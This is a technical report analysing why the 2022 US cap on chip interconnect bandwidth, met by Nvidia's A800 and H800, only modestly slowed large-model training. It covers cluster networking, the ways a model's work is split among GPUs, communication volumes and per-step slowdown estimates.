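# Why caps on chip-to-chip bandwidth left large-scale AI training largely intact

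## What the rule capped and how a training cluster is connected

Companies train large language models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. A single GPU would need centuries for one of the bigger training runs, and the model would not fit in its memory, so developers spread the work over thousands of GPUs. Because these GPUs all work on one computation, they have to exchange intermediate results repeatedly. If the links between them are slow, the expensive chips sit idle until the data arrives.

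In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted sales of AI chips to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set one limit on a chip's arithmetic speed and another on the speed of its links to other chips, and only chips that reached both limits needed a licence. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, slowed the links on its A100 and H100, kept their arithmetic at full speed, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800.

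Nvidia launched the A800 in late 2022 and the H800 on 21 March 2023, according to Technical City's *H800 SXM5* for the latter date. Sales ended with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), an October rule that required a licence for both chips and took effect on 17 November.

### From one chip to a cluster

A data-center GPU is in the same package as its own fast memory. On the H100, that memory delivers 3,350 GB/s, according to Nvidia's data sheet. (GB means gigabytes and Gb means gigabits; a gigabyte is eight gigabits.) The GPU can reach anything outside the package only through links, which get slower with distance.

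The other GPUs nearest to a given GPU are in the same server, which engineers call a node. Nodes in large training clusters mostly hold eight GPUs, although boards with four also exist. Within a node, Nvidia's own link, NVLink, connects every GPU to a handful of switch chips called NVSwitches, so any GPU can send data to any other without going through a third. Nvidia (2020) advertised such a node as working like "a single gigantic GPU". These fast links make up the scale-up network.

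Lockwood's online notes list 12 NVLink connections on an A100 and 18 on an H100, each carrying 25 GB/s in each direction. That gives the A100 300 GB/s each way and the H100 450 GB/s. Nvidia advertises the sum of both directions, 600 and 900 GB/s, but only the one-way figure matters for a GPU that is waiting for incoming data.

Each GPU also connects to the node's CPU and to its network card over PCIe, the standard bus inside computers. Nvidia (2022) lists 64 GB/s each way for the H100's PCIe connection and 32 GB/s for the previous PCIe generation, which the A100 uses.

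The scale-out network connects the nodes. Traffic leaves one node through a network interface card (NIC), crosses one or more network switches, and enters another node through a NIC there. InfiniBand, a network built for supercomputers, is a common choice, and Nvidia (2024) also offers 400 Gb/s Ethernet for the same servers. Each GPU usually has its own NIC. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes H800 nodes with eight GPUs and eight InfiniBand NICs, each running at 400 Gb/s, which is 50 GB/s each way. Clusters of A100s typically used the previous generation of InfiniBand, at half that speed.

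NVLink and network speeds are easy to confuse because Nvidia quotes NVLink bandwidth in bytes for both directions combined, while network vendors quote bits in one direction. An H800's 400 GB/s NVLink carries 200 GB/s each way, while its 400 Gb/s NIC carries 50 GB/s each way.

At rated speeds, an H100 takes about 2.2 milliseconds to send one gigabyte over NVLink and 20 through its NIC, a ratio of nine to one. An H800 takes 5 milliseconds over NVLink and the same 20 through its NIC, a ratio of four to one. Real links are slower than their ratings, but the H800's ratio is about the same in practice. Zhao and colleagues got about 160 of its NVLink's 200 GB/s and assumed 40 of its NIC's 50. The cap narrowed the gap, but NVLink remained much faster than the NIC.

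### The threshold

The limits were in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the US government's list of goods that may need an export licence. The entry covered any chip with an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" of at least 600 GB/s, excluding only traffic to and from volatile memory. Volatile memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and it includes the fast memory in a GPU's package.

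For the entry to cover it, the same chip also had to score at least 4,800 for arithmetic, which is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, a chip reaches that score with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The A100 does 312 trillion, for a score of 4,992, and the H100 scores more than three times as high. A chip that fell below either limit was outside the entry, and Nvidia chose to reduce the bandwidth of the links.

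The wording closed some loopholes. The rule counted bandwidth in both directions, as Nvidia's advertising does. It used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, even if the link was slower in practice. It also covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden rate, which suggests that a software limit the buyer could undo would not have exempted a chip.

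On a plain reading, PCIe counts toward the cap. The entry names neither PCIe nor NVLink, but it refers to all inputs and outputs, and a GPU's PCIe connection leads to a processor and a NIC, neither of which is memory. A commenter later asked the Bureau of Industry and Security how to calculate the rate over all inputs and outputs. The bureau pointed to its revised technical notes, and the main change it described there concerned the arithmetic score.

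The two Chinese versions stay under the 600 GB/s limit even when NVLink and PCIe bandwidth are added together. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a product guide from the server maker Lenovo, lists 400 GB/s of NVLink and 64 GB/s of PCIe for the A800, a total of 464 GB/s. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs* lists 400 GB/s and 128 GB/s for the H800, a total of 528 GB/s. The A100 had reached the limit with NVLink alone, because the limit began at exactly 600 GB/s.

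Nvidia left some room under the cap. Each NVLink connection adds 50 GB/s, counting both directions, so 400 GB/s is eight connections. Ten connections on the A800 (564 GB/s with PCIe) or nine on the H800 (578 GB/s with PCIe) would also have complied.

### The four chips side by side

Nvidia sells these GPUs as plug-in cards for ordinary servers and as SXM modules, which sit together on a board and are the usual form in large training clusters. The table covers the 80 GB SXM versions. BF16 is a 16-bit number format common in training, and a TFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations per second.

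| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak BF16 compute (TFLOPS) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2,039 | 2,039 | 3,350 | 3,350 |
| NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| NVLink, each way (GB/s) | 300 | 200 | 450 | 200 |
| PCIe, both directions (GB/s) | 64 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| NVLink plus PCIe, as the rule counted (GB/s) | 664 | 464 | 1,028 | 528 |
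| Usual NIC per GPU | 200 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |
| NIC, each way (GB/s) | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Double-precision compute (TFLOPS) | 9.7 | 9.7 | 34 | reduced |

The A100's figures come from Nvidia's data sheet and the A800's from Lenovo Press. Nvidia lists 1,979 TFLOPS for the H100 in BF16, but that number assumes the chip can skip zeros in the data. Lockwood lists both that number and the figure without zero-skipping, 989, which is the kind of figure the 2022 rule used. The H800's compute and memory figures here are the H100's, because Lenovo states in Manuals+'s *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs* that the two chips differ in NVLink speed and double-precision performance.

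Physicists and weather forecasters need double precision, which is arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. Language-model training uses mostly 16-bit numbers, and some recent models partly use 8-bit ones, so the H800's loss of double-precision performance did not matter for that work. The A800 kept the A100's double-precision performance, and the only difference Lenovo Press names between those two chips is NVLink speed.

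The 400 GB/s limit constrained the H800 much more than the A800, because the H800 does about three times as much arithmetic and needs proportionally more data. For every thousand operations at peak speed, an A100 can receive 0.96 bytes over NVLink, an A800 0.64, an H100 0.46 and an H800 only 0.20. Even with its reduced bandwidth, the A800 had more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than the unrestricted H100. A good result on A800s is therefore weak evidence about H800s.

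### What the cap left alone

The rule left arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth unchanged. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* pointed out in October 2023 that the earlier restrictions had never limited the performance of the processors Chinese companies could buy.

The NICs also kept their usual speed. A 400 Gb/s NIC uses at most 100 GB/s of the H800's PCIe connection, both directions together, and that connection stayed under the 600 GB/s limit at full width. The entry did not restrict network switches either. A switch with 64 ports at 400 Gb/s moves 3,200 GB/s each way, far more than 600, but the entry also required a level of arithmetic performance that a switch does not reach. The Bureau of Industry and Security also wrote in 2023 that it had not meant the controls for telecommunications equipment, and that it would not class a router or switch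 as a computer.

The limit applied per chip, so it did not cap how many chips a buyer could connect. Another part of the 2022 rule came closer to doing so by restricting certain goods bound for a "supercomputer" in China. KPMG (2022) quotes the definition as a system with at least 100 petaflops (100,000 TFLOPS) of double-precision or 200 petaflops of single-precision (32-bit) compute within 41,600 cubic feet. If the H800 kept the H100's ordinary single-precision rating of 67 TFLOPS, about 3,000 of them in that space would meet the definition. For the A800, the number is between 5,000 and 10,000, depending on which of its double-precision ratings applies.

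It is hard to tell how much this mattered in practice. Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" held DeepSeek's cluster to just over two thousand GPUs, although its network design could have supported 16,384. They do not name the constraints, and a shortage of licensed chips would fit the description as well as the supercomputer clause does.

### What "largely intact" can mean

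The US government came to think that its cap had achieved little. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security's belief that chips such as the A800 and H800 could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", though it is unclear from this phrase how close they came or by what measure. The bureau's 2023 rule dropped interconnect bandwidth as a test for restricted chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

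The weakest claim is that the training run remains possible, and there is little doubt about that. A slower link delivers the same numbers later, so the resulting model can be the same. The run may take longer, or the developer may have to pay for more chips to keep to the original schedule. Throughput figures also omit other effects, such as the time engineers spend working around the link or a model design chosen to suit it.

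In each training step, the cluster processes a batch of text, works out how every parameter of the model should change, and applies the changes. The step time is how long this takes. A large run repeats the step many thousands of times, so a 10% longer step time makes the run 10% longer.

To compare clusters of different sizes, engineers use model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the model's useful arithmetic per second as a share of the chips' peak:

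MFU = F / (N × P × T)

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model needs for one step, N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each chip, and T is the step time. Time that chips spend waiting for data increases T but not F, so MFU falls.

In a hypothetical but realistic example, a training run that needs 10²⁵ operations takes about 73 days on 4,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 TFLOPS, at an MFU of 40%. If slower links lengthen every step by 10%, MFU drops to about 36% and the run takes about 80 days. The developer could avoid the extra week by paying for 10% more hardware, for a total of 4,400 chips, provided the bigger cluster ran as efficiently as the smaller one.

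The H800 has the same peak compute as the H100, so the same MFU on both chips means the same useful work per chip. This makes MFU a convenient but imperfect measure of the cap's effect, because MFU also depends on the model, the software and how the work is divided among GPUs. An H800 cluster's MFU is therefore informative about the cap only when compared with that of an H100 cluster doing similar work.

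## Which ways of splitting a model rely on the links inside a server

The cap mattered for training large models only because it slowed NVLink, so its effect on a run depends on how much of the run's traffic goes over NVLink. Developers largely determine this when they choose how to divide the work among the GPUs. There are four common ways to divide it, and a large run usually combines two or three.

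A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models, each layer has an attention block, which updates each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Training runs the text forward through the layers, then backward to compute the gradients, which determine how each parameter should change.

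A layer's activations are the numbers it passes to the next layer. If a GPU processes b sequences of s tokens each, and each token's vector has h numbers, the activations are b × s × h numbers, or 2bsh bytes in a 16-bit format. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, has 96 layers and a width (h) of 12,288. For one sequence of 2,048 tokens, each layer's activations take up about 50 MB. GPUs usually process one or a few sequences at a time, called a microbatch, and work through many microbatches in each training step.

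### All-reduce, all-gather and all-to-all

GPUs that share a computation trade data in groups, and a few standard exchanges cover nearly all of it. In an all-reduce, every GPU starts with its own version of a block of numbers and ends with the sum of all the versions. The usual method arranges the n GPUs in a ring and cuts the block into n pieces. In each round, every GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to the piece. After n − 1 rounds, each GPU has the finished sum for one piece. Another n − 1 rounds pass the finished pieces around until every GPU has them all. For a block of D bytes, each GPU sends:

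bytes sent = 2 × (n − 1)/n × D

In a ring all-reduce across eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 times the size of the block of data being summed, and that amount stays below twice the block for any number of GPUs. Engineers also run the rounds that add the data on their own, as a reduce-scatter, and the rounds that share the sums on their own, as an all-gather. Each requires a GPU to send half as much data as the all-reduce.

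In an all-to-all, every GPU in a group sends different data to every other GPU, and none of that data is added together along the way.

McClure, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance*, associate all-reduce with data parallelism, all-gather with tensor parallelism and all-to-all with mixture-of-experts models. They expect most individual exchanges to stay on one network, either scale-up or scale-out. The links a training run uses therefore depend mostly on which group of GPUs the developer puts in the same node.

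### Data parallelism and sharding

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different text. Once per step, the GPUs sum their gradients with an all-reduce so that every copy gets the same update. With N parameters, 2-byte gradients and d copies, each GPU sends 2(d − 1)/d × 2N bytes. Part of this transfer can overlap with the backward pass, because the gradients of the last layers are ready while the GPU is still computing those of the first. This reduces exposed communication, the time a GPU sits idle waiting for a transfer.

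Large models need too much memory for plain data parallelism. *ZeRO* (2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter during training, most of them for the optimizer, which keeps running statistics on each parameter. A full copy of a model with 7.5 billion parameters therefore needs 120 GB on every GPU, and an A100 has 80 GB. Batch size also limits data parallelism, because each copy needs at least one sequence per step. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 1,536 sequences per step, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), so data parallelism alone could have used at most 1,536 of the roughly 10,000 GPUs in that run.

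ZeRO reduces the memory each GPU needs by sharding, or storing on each GPU only a slice of the data that every GPU used to store in full. ZeRO-1 shards the optimizer's data, ZeRO-2 also shards the gradients, and ZeRO-3 also shards the parameters. PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, has its own version of ZeRO-3 called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). For the 7.5-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, ZeRO-3 cuts the 120 GB on each GPU to 1.9 GB.

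ZeRO-1 and ZeRO-2 send no more data than ordinary data parallelism. ZeRO-3 sends 50% more, because each GPU no longer stores all the parameters it needs. As *ZeRO++* (2023) describes, the GPUs all-gather the parameters for the forward pass, discard them after use, all-gather them again for the backward pass, and then run a reduce-scatter on the gradients. For GPT-3, each GPU sends about a terabyte per step, however many GPUs share the work.

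Narayanan and colleagues trained a GPT-3-sized model on A100s, with ZeRO-3 as the only form of splitting and a fixed batch of 1,536 sequences. Each chip sustained 144 TFLOPS on 384 GPUs but only 44 on 1,536. With four times as many GPUs, each had a quarter of the arithmetic to do but just as many parameters to fetch. A combination of pipeline, tensor and data parallelism still reached 141 TFLOPS per chip on 1,536 GPUs. The researchers attribute the difference to traffic between nodes, which a faster NVLink alone would not reduce.

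A data-parallel group often includes GPUs in the same node and in other nodes, and a hierarchical exchange can then use both kinds of link. Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues (2023), in *Rail-only*, a proposal from MIT and Meta for a cheaper cluster network, give the time for a hierarchical all-gather. Suppose that a group has x GPUs in each of y nodes, that C_F is the speed of the links within a node and C_S the speed of each GPU's NIC, and that the complete data is D bytes:

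time = (y − 1)D / (x × y × C_S) + (x − 1)D / (x × C_F)

The first term is the time spent on the network, where the GPUs in the same position in each node, called a rail, gather their share of the data. Each NIC therefore handles only 1/x of the total. The second term is the time spent on NVLink, where the GPUs within each node exchange what they have gathered until each has the full set. The formula ignores start-up delays, which matter little for large transfers.

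In an all-gather of 1 GB across 16 nodes of eight H100s, the network phase takes 2.3 milliseconds at rated speeds and the NVLink phase takes 1.9. On H800s, the capped NVLink phase takes 4.4 milliseconds, which raises the total from 4.3 to 6.7, an increase of more than half. That is still about three times as fast as sending everything through the NICs, which would take about 20 milliseconds on either chip.

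The H800's slower NVLink hardly matters for ordinary data parallelism, which exchanges gradients only once per step. It matters more for sharding methods that rely on links within the node. According to *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024), ZeRO++ keeps a second set of parameter shards within each node, so that all-gathers of parameters can skip the slow network between nodes. This moves traffic onto NVLink, so the method helps less on an H800 than on an H100.

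### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers, called a stage. When a stage finishes a microbatch, it sends 2bsh bytes of activations to the next stage, which returns gradients of the same size in the backward pass. For GPT-3 that is 50 MB each way per sequence, whether a stage holds one layer or 20, and a 400 Gb/s NIC sends it in about a millisecond. Each stage exchanges data only with its neighbours, which makes pipeline parallelism the natural choice for splitting a model across nodes.

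The main drawback of pipelining is idle time. The last stage has nothing to do until the first microbatch reaches it, and it finishes first, then waits while the backward pass returns to the first stage. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the useful computing time, or about 11% for eight stages and 64 microbatches. Narayanan and colleagues reduced it by giving each GPU several smaller groups of layers from different parts of the model. With v groups per GPU, the idle time falls by a factor of v, but the traffic grows by the same factor.

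They also used NVLink to reduce traffic between nodes. When the eight GPUs of a node split each layer among themselves, they all end up with the same activations, so sending eight copies to the next node would be wasteful. Instead, each GPU sends an eighth through its own NIC, and the receiving GPUs combine the pieces with an all-gather over NVLink. This raised throughput by up to 11% in schedules with heavy pipeline traffic. A slower NVLink lengthens the all-gather, but the node runs this step only at stage boundaries.

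### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs. The common method comes from *Megatron-LM* (2019), in which Nvidia researchers trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs. In 2021, Narayanan and colleagues combined it with pipeline and data parallelism so that they could train models of up to a trillion parameters.

The feed-forward block multiplies the activations by a matrix A, which makes them four times as wide, applies a simple function to each number, and multiplies by a matrix B, which restores the original width. Megatron cuts A by columns and B by rows. Each GPU computes its own slice of the wide result, which is all it needs for its part of the multiplication by B. This gives each GPU a partial sum for every token, and the GPUs add these up in an all-reduce. The attention block is divided in much the same way and also ends in an all-reduce.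 In the backward pass, each GPU has only part of the gradient for each block's input, so the two blocks need two more all-reduces to add up the parts.

A layer therefore needs four all-reduces for every microbatch, each on 2bsh bytes. With t GPUs sharing the layer:

bytes sent per GPU, per layer and microbatch = 4 × 2(t − 1)/t × 2bsh = 16bsh(t − 1)/t

Narayanan and colleagues give half this figure because they count numbers rather than bytes. Many developers save memory by discarding activations after the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. Recomputing the whole layer repeats its two forward all-reduces, which raises the total to six.

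For GPT-3 on eight GPUs, each GPU sends about 350 MB per layer for every sequence. On an H100, this takes 0.8 milliseconds over NVLink at rated speed, while the GPU's share of the layer's arithmetic takes about 2.9 milliseconds at peak speed. If the eight GPUs were in eight different nodes, the transfer would take 7 milliseconds through the NICs, more than twice as long as the arithmetic. Overlapping the transfer with arithmetic does not help much, because the next operation needs the finished sum.

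This is why developers normally keep tensor parallelism inside a server. Narayanan and colleagues tested this on 64 A100s with a model of about 162 billion parameters, and throughput peaked when all eight GPUs in a server shared each layer and the pipeline ran across servers. They recommended tensor parallelism up to the number of GPUs in a server and pipeline parallelism beyond that.

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) introduced sequence parallelism, a variant of tensor parallelism that saves memory. In the original version, every GPU in the group stores a full copy of the activations between blocks. In the variant, each GPU stores the activations for only some of the tokens. The GPUs run an all-gather before each block and a reduce-scatter after it, and in the backward pass each all-gather becomes a reduce-scatter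 and vice versa. Each layer therefore needs four all-gathers and four reduce-scatters. These send as many bytes as four all-reduces, because an all-reduce is a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather.

The variant lets developers recompute far less, though it adds one all-gather in the backward pass. Korthikanti and colleagues overlap that all-gather with computation. They recompute only a part of the attention block that needs no exchange between GPUs, which also avoids repeating two all-reduces. On 2,240 A100s, their changes raised the MFU of a 530-billion-parameter model from 42.1% to 54.2%. Less recomputation would also help an H800, because it reduces NVLink traffic.

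The advice to fill the node assumes that NVLink is much faster than the network. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, tested it on nodes where the gap is smaller. They do not name the chip, but its Hopper design, 80 GB of memory, peak of 989 TFLOPS and 400 GB/s of NVLink fit the H800. On 16 of these GPUs, a 39-billion-parameter model trained 1.17 times as fast with four GPUs per layer and four pipeline stages as it did with eight GPUs per layer and two stages. The faster setup also used smaller microbatches, so the speedup may not come entirely from the split.

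The formula suggests why a developer with slow NVLink would use four pipeline stages instead of two. Each GPU then holds half as many layers, and (t − 1)/t drops from 7/8 to 3/4, which together cut its tensor-parallel traffic by 57%. However, the longer pipeline has more idle time.

Some developers don't use tensor parallelism at all. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes splitting the model into 16 pipeline stages and using expert and data parallelism for the rest, and says that memory savings made "costly" tensor parallelism unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues later gave the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth as the reason for avoiding it, and the two explanations can both be true. But the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, also with 16 pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism, on H200s, which have full-speed NVLink. Its developers skipped tensor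 parallelism simply because the model fitted in memory without it.

### Expert parallelism

DeepSeek-V3 and A.X K1 are both mixture-of-experts models. In such a model, some or all of the feed-forward blocks consist of many separate networks, called experts, and a small router picks K of them for each token. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts DeepSeek-V3 at 685 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for each token. Because each expert is small, splitting one across GPUs would leave each GPU with multiplications too small to run efficiently. Expert parallelism instead puts whole experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts.

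Each GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts (the dispatch), and these return the results (the combine). Both are all-to-all exchanges. If a GPU has T tokens and the experts are on e GPUs, Nvidia's report gives the volume of one all-to-all as:

numbers sent per GPU = T × K × h × (e − 1)/e

At 16 bits that is twice as many bytes. Training needs four of these exchanges per expert layer, a dispatch and a combine in both the forward and backward passes. Li and colleagues recorded the traffic of a small model and found that the backward pass retraces the forward one, because the gradients have to go back to the same experts.

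Expert parallelism can move about as much data per token as tensor parallelism. If a token visits eight experts spread over 64 GPUs, the dispatch and combine of the forward pass move its vector just under 16 times in total. When eight GPUs share an ordinary feed-forward block through tensor parallelism, their forward all-reduce moves each token's vector 14 times. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) argues that expert parallelism never has to send more than tensor parallelism over the same group, because a token needs to reach a GPU only once, even if several of its experts are there. The argument is about running models, but it should also hold for training, because the backward pass repeats the same exchanges for both methods.

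Where the tokens travel depends on how widely the developer spreads the experts. With eight GPUs in one node, all of the traffic uses NVLink. With 64 GPUs in eight nodes, as in DeepSeek-V3, an even spread sends seven eighths of it to other nodes. The volume per GPU barely changes, because (e − 1)/e only rises from 0.88 to 0.98, but most of it moves from NVLink to the slower links between nodes. Nvidia estimates that unoptimized all-to-all exchanges can take up to 60% of training time in models like DeepSeek-V3. A.X K1's developers stopped at eight-way expert parallelism because their network prevented proportional gains beyond that.

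NVLink can still play a part when the experts are on many nodes. A GPU can send tokens over the network only to GPUs in its own rail, which then forward them over NVLink to the right GPU in their node. Wang and colleagues calculate that this forwarding makes a large all-to-all longer by about the ratio of network bandwidth to NVLink bandwidth, which is 8% on A100 nodes and 11% on H100 nodes. On an H800, the ratio is 25%. This is an upper estimate of the slowdown because it assumes that the NVLink transfer starts only after the network transfer has finished, and DeepSeek's engineers ran the two at the same time.

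### Where the bytes go in a combined run

Wang and colleagues calculated the traffic of complete training runs from the model settings rather than measuring it on a running cluster. They used four GPT models from Narayanan and colleagues' paper, with 146 billion to one trillion parameters, trained on up to 3,072 A100s in nodes of eight. Tensor parallelism split each layer among the GPUs within a node, and pipeline and data parallelism ran between nodes.

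Tensor parallelism accounted for over 75% of the bytes sent. In the trillion-parameter model, GPU pairs that exchanged data within a node moved about 300 GB, while pairs that did so across nodes moved only about 6 GB. Over 99% of all possible pairs exchanged nothing. Wang and colleagues used this to argue that clusters have more network switches than they need. The same pattern is a problem under the export cap, because most of the traffic in these runs was on the links that the cap slowed.

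The volume formulas allow a rough check of Wang and colleagues' figures. The trillion-parameter model had 128 layers with a width of 25,600, divided among 64 stages of eight GPUs, and six such copies shared a batch of 3,072 sequences. By the formulas, each GPU sends 6.6 GB of gradients per step and 6.7 GB each way across a simple pipeline boundary, which agrees well with their results. Tensor parallelism comes to about 750 GB per GPU even without recomputation, more than double their figure, so if anything they understated how much these runs depended on NVLink.

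NVLink on the A100 is 12 times as fast as the usual NIC, but this only partly offsets the difference in traffic between them. At rated speeds, sending 300 GB over NVLink takes a second, while sending 6 GB through the NIC takes about a quarter of a second.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on smaller clusters. When they trained GPT models with 39 to 145 billion parameters on up to 64 of the GPUs that appear to be H800s, tensor parallelism produced more than 99% of the bytes sent. Across these and two older kinds of GPU, tensor-parallel transfers took 85–99% of the communication time and 10–45% of the whole training step. Pipeline and data-parallel transfers took about 1% of the step. Most of the tests had only one or two copies of the model, but Li and colleagues expect the data-parallel share to remain small in larger runs because each GPU's memory limits the size of its gradients.

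Mixture-of-experts models have a different traffic pattern. For a small one with 128 experts on 128 A100s, Wang and colleagues calculated that all-to-all exchanges, which connected every GPU with every other, made up 27% of the traffic.

The table lists what each GPU sends, assuming 16-bit numbers. N is the number of parameters a GPU computes with, and d, t and e are the numbers of GPUs that share the work in data, tensor and expert parallelism.

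| Strategy | Bytes each GPU sends | Usual link | Exposure to an NVLink cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, ZeRO-1 and ZeRO-2 | 4N(d − 1)/d per step | Network, plus NVLink within a node | Low |
| ZeRO-3 and FSDP | About 6N per step | Network and NVLink | Moderate if the all-gathers use the node, otherwise low |
| Pipeline parallelism | 2bsh each way per boundary and microbatch | Network | Low |
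| Tensor parallelism, with or without sequence parallelism | 16bsh(t − 1)/t per layer and microbatch | NVLink | High |
| Expert parallelism within a node | 8TKh(e − 1)/e per expert layer and microbatch | NVLink | High |
| Expert parallelism across nodes | 8TKh(e − 1)/e per expert layer and microbatch | Network, often with a last leg over NVLink | Low to moderate |

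## How much a slower NVLink lengthens a training step

The cap lengthens a training step only through exposed communication, which is time spent waiting for a transfer while no computation is running. A transfer that overlaps with computation adds no time unless it takes longer than the computation.

### The slowdown formula

Suppose that an H100 spends a share f of each step waiting for NVLink. Its NVLink is 2.25 times as fast as an H800's (900/400), so on an H800 the waiting takes 2.25 times as long, while the rest of the step takes the same time as before:

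H800 step time / H100 step time = (1 − f) + 2.25f = 1 + 1.25f

The A100's NVLink is 1.5 times as fast as the A800's, so the ratio for those two chips is 1 + 0.5f.

An H800's training step is 10% longer than an H100's if the H100 spends 8% of its step waiting for NVLink, and 30% longer if it spends 24%. The H800's step can be at most 2.25 times as long, and only if the H100 spends the whole step waiting for NVLink. The A800 slows down much less: its step is 4% longer than an A100's if the A100 spends 8% of its step waiting, and at most 1.5 times as long.

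The formula holds everything except NVLink constant, which suits these chips.

Sometimes the only available measurement comes from the capped chip. If an H800 spends a share g of its step waiting for NVLink, that step is 1/(1 − 5g/9) times as long as an H100's. When g is 20%, the step is 12.5% longer. Treating that 20% as f, the share measured on an H100, would give 25%, double the correct figure.

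*Domino* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that communication took 17% of the step when a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model was trained on one server of eight uncapped H100s, split only by tensor parallelism. If all of that time was spent waiting for NVLink, the step would take 21% longer on H800s. The true figure is probably lower, because an all-reduce also has to wait for the slowest GPU to join it, and a slower link does not lengthen that wait. On four servers the share rose to 43%, but the formula does not apply there because much of the traffic crossed InfiniBand, which the cap did not slow.

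### One layer of a GPT-3-sized model

The size of the model also gives an estimate of f. With tensor parallelism, every layer repeats the same arithmetic and the same transfers, so one layer is enough for the estimate. The example used here is a layer with GPT-3's width of 12,288, processing one sequence of 2,048 tokens and split across the eight GPUs of a node.

By the tensor-parallel formula, each GPU sends about 352 MB over the layer's four all-reduces.

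The layer has about 12h² parameters, or 1.81 billion, with 4h² in the attention block and 8h² in the feed-forward block. For each token, a forward pass takes two operations per parameter and a backward pass takes four. At six operations per parameter per token, 2,048 tokens take 22.3 trillion operations, or about 2.8 trillion (2.8 TFLOP) for each of the eight GPUs. Comparing the tokens with one another in the attention block adds about 3%, which the example leaves out because it would change the results by less than half a percentage point.

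GPUs do not reach their peak speed in practice. At 60% of peak, an A100 or A800 does 187 TFLOPS and an H100 or H800 does 593. The table assumes that every link runs at its rated speed and that no transfer overlaps with arithmetic.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (ms) | 14.9 | 14.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| NVLink transfers (ms) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Whole layer (ms) | 16.0 | 16.6 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
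| Share of time in transfers | 7% | 11% | 14% | 27% |
| Longer than on the uncapped chip | – | 4% | – | 18% |

The H800 takes about 18% longer than the H100 for this layer, and the A800 takes about 4% longer than the A100. Transfers take the same time on both capped chips. But the H100 computes about 3.2 times as fast as the A100, while its NVLink is only 1.5 times as fast, so transfers take up twice as large a share of its time even before any cap. If Nvidia had slowed the H100's links by the same factor as the A100's, the H800 would have taken 7% longer than the H100. The rest of the slowdown comes from the deeper cut, to 1/2.25 of the original speed instead of 1/1.5.

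The H800 still finishes the layer about 2.5 times as fast as an uncapped A100, a chip from the previous generation.

The 18% loss depends on the assumptions, most of all that the GPU computes at 60% of its peak speed. If better software lets the GPU compute more efficiently, it finishes the arithmetic sooner but waits for the same transfers, so the loss grows to 23% at 80% of peak. At 40% of peak, it shrinks to 13%. Recomputing whole layers to save memory raises the loss to about 20%, because it increases traffic by half but arithmetic by only a third.

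Real links also fall short of their rated speeds. *FlexLink* (Shen, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) reports a throughput of 107 GB/s for all-reduces of 256 MB blocks on a server with eight H800s. Each GPU sends 1.75 times the block size, so its NVLink was carrying about 187 GB/s out of a possible 200. Li and colleagues measured about the same speed in all-reduces among four GPUs with the H800's specifications.

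The all-reduces in the example are much smaller, at 50 MB each, and small transfers use less of the link's bandwidth. In Shen and colleagues' tests with four GPUs, all-reduces of 32 and 64 MB were about a tenth slower than those of 256 MB. If links on both chips run at 85% of their rated speed, the H800's loss rises from 18% to just over 20%.

FlexLink is designed to recover some of this loss by sending part of the traffic between GPUs in a node over PCIe and the NICs, which are often idle while NVLink is busy. Among eight H800s, it made all-gathers up to 24% faster but all-reduces only 2% faster, because all-reduces need 14 rounds of sending instead of seven and the slower paths delay each round. Shen and colleagues tested only the transfers, not a training run.

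### Wider models and smaller groups

The example can be turned into a general rule. Dividing the transfer time by the arithmetic time gives their ratio r, where A is the arithmetic speed that the GPU actually reaches, C is the one-way speed of NVLink, h is the model's width and t is the number of GPUs that share a layer:

r = [16bsh(t − 1)/(tC)] / [72bsh²/(tA)] = 2(t − 1)A / (9hC)

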